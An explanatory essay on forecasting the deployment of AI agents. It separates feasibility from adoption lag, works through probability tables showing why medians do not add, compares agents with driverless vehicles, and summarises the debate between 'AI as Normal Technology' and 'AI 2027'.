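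Evidence about whole organisations is more limited. METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 65 percent of employees whose organisations had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but such self-reports can be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial also believed AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down.

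Economists have found small effects of AI on jobs, mostly for young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent on pay or hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They did find a 14 percent fall in the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations, but it was barely statistically significant.

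The American results could partly reflect the end of the technology industry's hiring boom in 2022, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove such effects by comparing workers within the same firm. All three studies also cover a period when people mostly used chatbots, and agents that could work for hours were new or did not yet exist.

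## How to forecast the deployment of AI agents

Many of the panels that forecast driverless cars, ships and aircraft gave a single date for an event they had not defined closely. A forecaster of AI agents can avoid most of their mistakes by working in this order:

1. Name the task, the place and the level of use that counts as deployment.
2. Forecast when an agent will be able to do the task to a stated standard, with probabilities for several years instead of one date.
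3. List what else has to happen before use reaches that level, and which of those things can happen at the same time.
4. Estimate how long they will take from earlier cases that resemble the task.
5. Combine the two sets of probabilities into one forecast of deployment.
6. Write down in advance which events would change it.

### Naming the level of use

Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend heavily on what level of use is counted. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a 2024 survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys covered different doctors and used different questions,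 and either figure could be used to settle a bet on whether "doctors use AI to make decisions".

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes three levels of AI adoption by firms. A firm uses AI if it applies it in at least one function, and integrates it if AI is part of recurring processes. Full "agentic transformation" begins when agents help to prepare, carry out or check work under rules that people can audit and override. Most surveys of firms measure only the lowest level.

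Adoption also varies by country. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than half of people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use general-purpose AI, but fewer than 10 percent do in many poorer countries.

Readers of other people's forecasts also need to check which event each one predicts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), separates three events: a system with the capability exists, companies build it into widely used products, and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. An AI researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The report itself mistakenly describes the date AI researchers gave for full automation of labour as requiring "economic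 deployment", although the question they answered was only about feasibility.

### Why the two medians do not add

Suppose a forecaster thinks an agent will first be able to do some task in 2027, 2028 or 2029, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. The forecaster also thinks it will then take one, two or four years for use to reach the level named in the forecast, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. If the lag doesn't depend on the feasibility date, the median deployment date is 2031. Adding the median lag of two years to the median feasibility date of 2027 gives 2029, which is two years too early.

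If the lag doesn't depend on the feasibility date, there are nine possible outcomes. Each cell gives the deployment year and its probability.

| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible in 2027 | 2028: 0.11 | 2029: 0.1925 | 2031: 0.2475 |
| Feasible in 2028 | 2029: 0.05 | 2030: 0.0875 | 2032: 0.1125 |
| Feasible in 2029 | 2030: 0.04 | 2031: 0.07 | 2033: 0.09 |

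Adding the cells up to each year gives a chance of deployment of 0.35 by 2029, 0.48 by 2030 and 0.80 by 2031. The median deployment date is therefore 2031, two years later than the sum of the medians. A four-year lag has a probability of just under half, so it doesn't affect the median lag, but every outcome with that lag falls in 2031 or later. Averages, unlike medians, can always be added. The average feasibility date is 2027.65 and the average lag is 2.7 years, so the average deployment date is 2030.35.

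The lag probably depends on the feasibility date, and a later date can go with either a longer or a shorter lag. An agent that makes rare, strange mistakes will take longer to meet the standard, and customers will also be slower to trust it, so a late date goes with a long lag. But if the other obstacles clear at times that don't depend on feasibility, a late date goes with a short lag. For example, the binding code for autonomous ships is due in 2032, so ships that are ready in 2031 would wait less time for it than ships that are ready in 2027. The last two columns of the next table show the strongest dependence between date and lag that the probabilities allow.

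| Chance of deployment by | Independent | Late date, long lag | Late date, short lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2029 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2030 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2031 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 2032 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2033 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Median** | **2031** | **2029** | **2030** |

The average is the same in all three columns. The medians add correctly only in the "late date, long lag" column, where outcomes fall into an early group and a late group, with none in 2030 or 2031. Reporting only "2029" from that column would give the correct median but mislead planners by leaving out the 45 percent chance of waiting until 2032 or 2033.

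### Obstacles one after another, or side by side

Suppose that connecting an agent to a hospital's records takes 6 months, a security review takes 12 and new contracts take 18. These jobs take three years if done one after another, but 18 months if done at the same time.

Obstacles that can be cleared in parallel still take longer than they seem to, because deployment has to wait for the last one, and nobody knows in advance which that will be. If three independent obstacles each have a 70 percent chance of being gone by the end of 2029, the chance that all three are gone is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent. A forecaster who considers each obstacle only separately can therefore be too optimistic about deployment.

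Some obstacles are also easier to date than others. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from capability to effect into four stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with programming: the language model, the code editor that uses it, individuals who make simple apps, and finally software that people tailor closely to themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that users' habits change slowly but predictably, while the timing of institutional reform is much harder to predict. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. A forecast therefore needs a much wider range for a lag that depends on a law or a professional body than for one that depends on staff learning a tool.

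### Choosing earlier cases for comparison

Comparisons with older technologies give lags of two to forty years. Anthropic (2025) estimates that AI reached in two years the level of adoption that took the internet about five. But Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after firms began to adopt electricity. These lags measure different things, since the AI figure counts people who have tried the technology, while the electricity figure reflects the results of rebuilding factories around it.

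How fast AI seems to be spreading also depends on the starting point. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares several technologies by dating three milestones for each: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For personal computers these are the microprocessor in 1971, machines such as the Apple II in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI they are the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022. Both technologies took ten years to go from breakthrough to mass standard, so AI's pace looks ordinary when measured from the breakthrough but fast when measured from the mass standard. The paper concludes that AI's diffusion at work has been fast "but not without precedent".

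Forecasters have few existing models to draw on. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a handful of quantitative studies of how AI spreads. In one of them, AI adoption at a single American university outpaced the classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34, but it would be unwise to apply that factor to other forecasts.

Firms' own plans also give no clear forecast. In Bonney and colleagues' data, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would rise from 18 to 22 percent within six months. By contrast, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that, on net, only 4 percent of firms expect to start using AI in the next three years. The second survey may include more firms that already use AI, which would leave fewer to start. Both surveys count any use of AI, so neither can show when firms will hand work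 over to agents.

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make older technologies the right comparison. This is a fair objection to comparing AI with "technology" in general, but a weaker one to comparing it with a particular earlier case that shares the features causing delay.

### Which uses of agents resemble transport

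Five features did much to slow the deployment of driverless vehicles: physical danger, the need for a licence or permit, liability, the cost of checking the system's work, and the need for owners to replace equipment. Uses of AI agents differ widely on all five. The ratings below are rough judgements and include a driverless taxi for comparison.

| Use | Physical danger | Licence or permit | Who answers for errors | Checking the work | Equipment to replace |
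| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxi | High | Yes | Operator | Many millions of miles | Every car |
| Repairing a company's own software | Usually none | No | The company | Often automatic | None |
| Answering customers | Rarely any | Rarely | The company | Cheap, by sampling | None |
| Drafting court filings | None | Yes | The lawyer | Slow | None |
| Deciding on loans | None | Yes | The lender | Losses appear years later | Old banking systems |
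| Renewing prescriptions | High | Yes | The clinician | Slow | Some record systems |
| Running farm machinery | High | Sometimes | The owner | On site | The machines |

Several lessons from transport apply even to the uses of AI agents that least resemble it. Waymo started service early by choosing easy streets, and a company can likewise let an agent handle routine refunds and pass everything else to staff. If experts picture an agent doing the whole job, the first service will arrive sooner than they expect. Wide adoption will then take longer than people would expect from seeing the first service.

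As with driverless cars, the savings from AI agents depend on how much supervision they need. An agent saves no labor if an employee rereads everything it writes, just as a driverless car saves none if a remote worker watches only that car. Agents can also have shared faults. If many companies rely on the same model, their agents could all fail on the same day, as Baidu's robotaxis did in Wuhan.

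Fleet replacement and city-by-city preparation mostly do not apply to AI agents. A Bass curve with coefficients from cars would therefore be a poor way to forecast the adoption of agents that work only on a computer, though it might suit agents that drive tractors.

### Two cases: repairing software and renewing prescriptions

The cost of checking separates these cases more than the ability of the agent does. Say a person needs H hours to do a task, checking an agent's attempt takes C hours, and a share s of attempts are good enough. If the person redoes the failures, the average time per task is

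C + (1 − s) × H

An agent saves time only if the time needed to check its work (C) is less than its success rate (s) times the time a person needs to do the task (H). Suppose a task takes a person four hours, the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the person redoes the failures. If checking takes half an hour, the average time per task falls to 1.7 hours, but if checking takes three hours, it rises to 4.2. With an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the averages are 0.9 and 3.4 hours. So even a much more capable agent saves little time when a professional still has to check nearly everything. The formula leaves out errors that the checker misses, which matter more in medicine than in most software.

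For software, a forecaster might define the event as "By the end of 2028, at least a tenth of US software companies with more than 50 staff will have let agents write and release routine fixes for six months without a person reading each change." Routine fixes are probably already feasible for agents that finish week-long software tasks about half the time, at least where good automatic tests exist. Adoption also requires tests that cover the system, access for the agent, a quick way to undo a change, and a manager willing to take responsibility for it. Each company can arrange all four at the same time without outside approval.

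Earlier tools for programmers are the best comparison. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 62 percent of programmers already used AI to help them code. Releasing code that nobody has read is a much bigger step, so even odds for 2028 seem reasonable. The forecast should move later if an unread change leads to a widely reported failure, or if large customers insist on human review. It should move earlier if published error rates show that agents break things less often than staff.

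For prescriptions, the event might be that by the end of 2030, in at least ten US states, ordinary patients with high blood pressure can renew a prescription through an agent, with no clinician reviewing each renewal. Proving safety would take much less testing than for cars. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians make one serious error in every 10,000 renewals. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, an agent would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse. Researchers could test it on past records first, without involving patients, though some harms would show up only later.

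Getting permission is the harder part. Suppose a trial takes 18 months, changing state rules takes 24, and agreeing cover with insurers takes 12. Done one after another, these steps take four and a half years, so a state that starts now would finish in mid-2031. If the state writes its rules while a supervised pilot runs, it would take three years and finish at the end of 2029. Ten states would take longer, since states differ as much over AI in medicine as they have over driverless taxis. The chance of meeting the 2030 date is therefore well below 50%, although one willing state could have a service years earlier. If a malpractice insurer published a price for covering the agent, that would be a stronger sign of progress than another test score.

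### The dispute over the speed of diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case for slow diffusion. They expect AI to change the economy as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. They argue that each stage from model to product to user to organisation has its own speed limit, and that many of the limits lie outside the AI. A better model does not shorten a clinical trial, for example, so even AI that improves its own design would not remove these outside limits.

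Their evidence comes largely from high-stakes decisions. They reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on statistical methods decades old. They also point to a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research within a few years, replied that this evidence covers only the most cautious users. In its view, the most aggressive users set the pace. Doctors and lawyers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to buy a system. Agents are general enough to fit into existing work as an assistant would, and they don't require a new fleet. The companies that build agents adopt them first, and do so with great skill and little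 regulation. The group adds that once AI is good enough, it can help remove the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) gives ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months as a clear example of fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the popular chart that compares this growth with that of social networks such as Instagram, which grow slowly at first because they are useless without friends on them. They note that ChatGPT then took about a year to go from 100 to 200 million users. That slowdown did not last, though, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million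 weekly users in early 2026.

The claim that agents can install themselves is the least tested of these. OpenAI has sent its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests installation still took skilled people in 2025. A coding agent can write much of the software that connects it to a company's systems, but people still have to sign contracts and persuade works councils.

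People also disagree about whether AI can improve without wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-driving cars took two decades because each improvement needed data from real roads, and safety limited how fast companies could expand. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets their essay as saying that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is widely deployed, except perhaps in programming, where laboratories can train AI directly. AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI could in principle learn with less data.

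Evidence from 2026 suggests that both are partly right. AI has improved very quickly on problems whose answers a computer can check. For open-ended work, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers leading agents produced.

### What each side predicted

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until "strong AGI", meaning systems that match the best humans at virtually everything people can do, but work faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if someone developed and deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

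| Prediction | Who made it | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could match the best humans on all standard benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Both sides | On course |
| AI will probably not discover new science independently by early 2029 | Both sides | Already wrong for mathematics |
| AI may still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Both sides | Open |
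| Strong AGI in 2030, 2033 or 2035 (three forecasters' medians) | *AI 2027* | Open |
| AI will not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | Narayanan and Kapoor | In doubt |
| People will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Narayanan and Kapoor | Open |

The benchmark forecast covers tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues, who made the test, reported that the best model scored 8 percent in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74 percent with tools.

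The forecast about science failed within a year, when agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It may hold longer for biology, because mathematics needs no laboratory and a computer can check its proofs. But even people famous for expecting fast progress had signed the forecast. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This differs somewhat from the case Narayanan and Kapoor described, because people may be glad to donate even though it costs them money.

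Narayanan would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26, a period that is almost over, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*. Agents now do a great deal unaided, but they still fell short of an employee when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work.

The sides disagree most about whether AI can take over AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it does, and by November 2026 they and Bommasani had founded a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards it. A forecaster can therefore consider two scenarios, one with fast deployment and one with slow. If the fast scenario has a 25 percent chance and a lag of one year, and the slow scenario has a 75 percent chance and a lag of ten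 years, the average lag is 7.75 years, which matches neither scenario. It is better to report both scenarios with their probabilities, and to update those probabilities as evidence on AI research comes in.

### How far a risk assessor can rely on slow adoption

How much time slow adoption gives governments depends on how many users a harm requires. Mass unemployment requires thousands of firms to hand over work to AI, so governments have time, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour policy can respond to effects as they appear. A cyberattack requires only one capable user, and a dangerous capability can matter long before most people use it, so for security they advise acting on what AI can do.

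Adoption figures describe typical users, so they are a poor guide to how soon attackers will use agents. Driverless taxis could harm people only in the few cities where a company ran them with a regulator's permission. Criminals can use agents without permission, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to remain widely available. For the least cautious users, the deployment lag may be only days.

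The lag between feasibility and adoption is also short inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. But a company that uses agents for its own research has deployed them, even if no customer sees them. This use would not appear in surveys of hospitals and banks.

Slow adoption can also increase risk. A hospital that takes five years to approve an agent may take just as long to approve AI that finds holes in its security, while its attackers need no approval. Both sides of the dispute agree that deploying AI can help defenders.

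Even for harms that need wide use, assessors should plan for a date earlier than the median. In the example with independent dates and lags, a safeguard ready in 2031, the median year, would come too late in 48 percent of cases. Planning for 2029 would cut that to 11 percent. An assessor should rely on a long lag only if a named obstacle causes it, such as a licence that agents can't yet hold, and should check regularly that the obstacle is still there.

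Sarma and colleagues propose that slow timelines should be reconsidered if AI systems either complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The first may happen soon, since METR's task horizon would pass two working weeks in the spring of 2027 if it kept growing at its recent pace. That horizon is the task length at which agents succeed half the time, so a system that finishes such projects reliably would come later.
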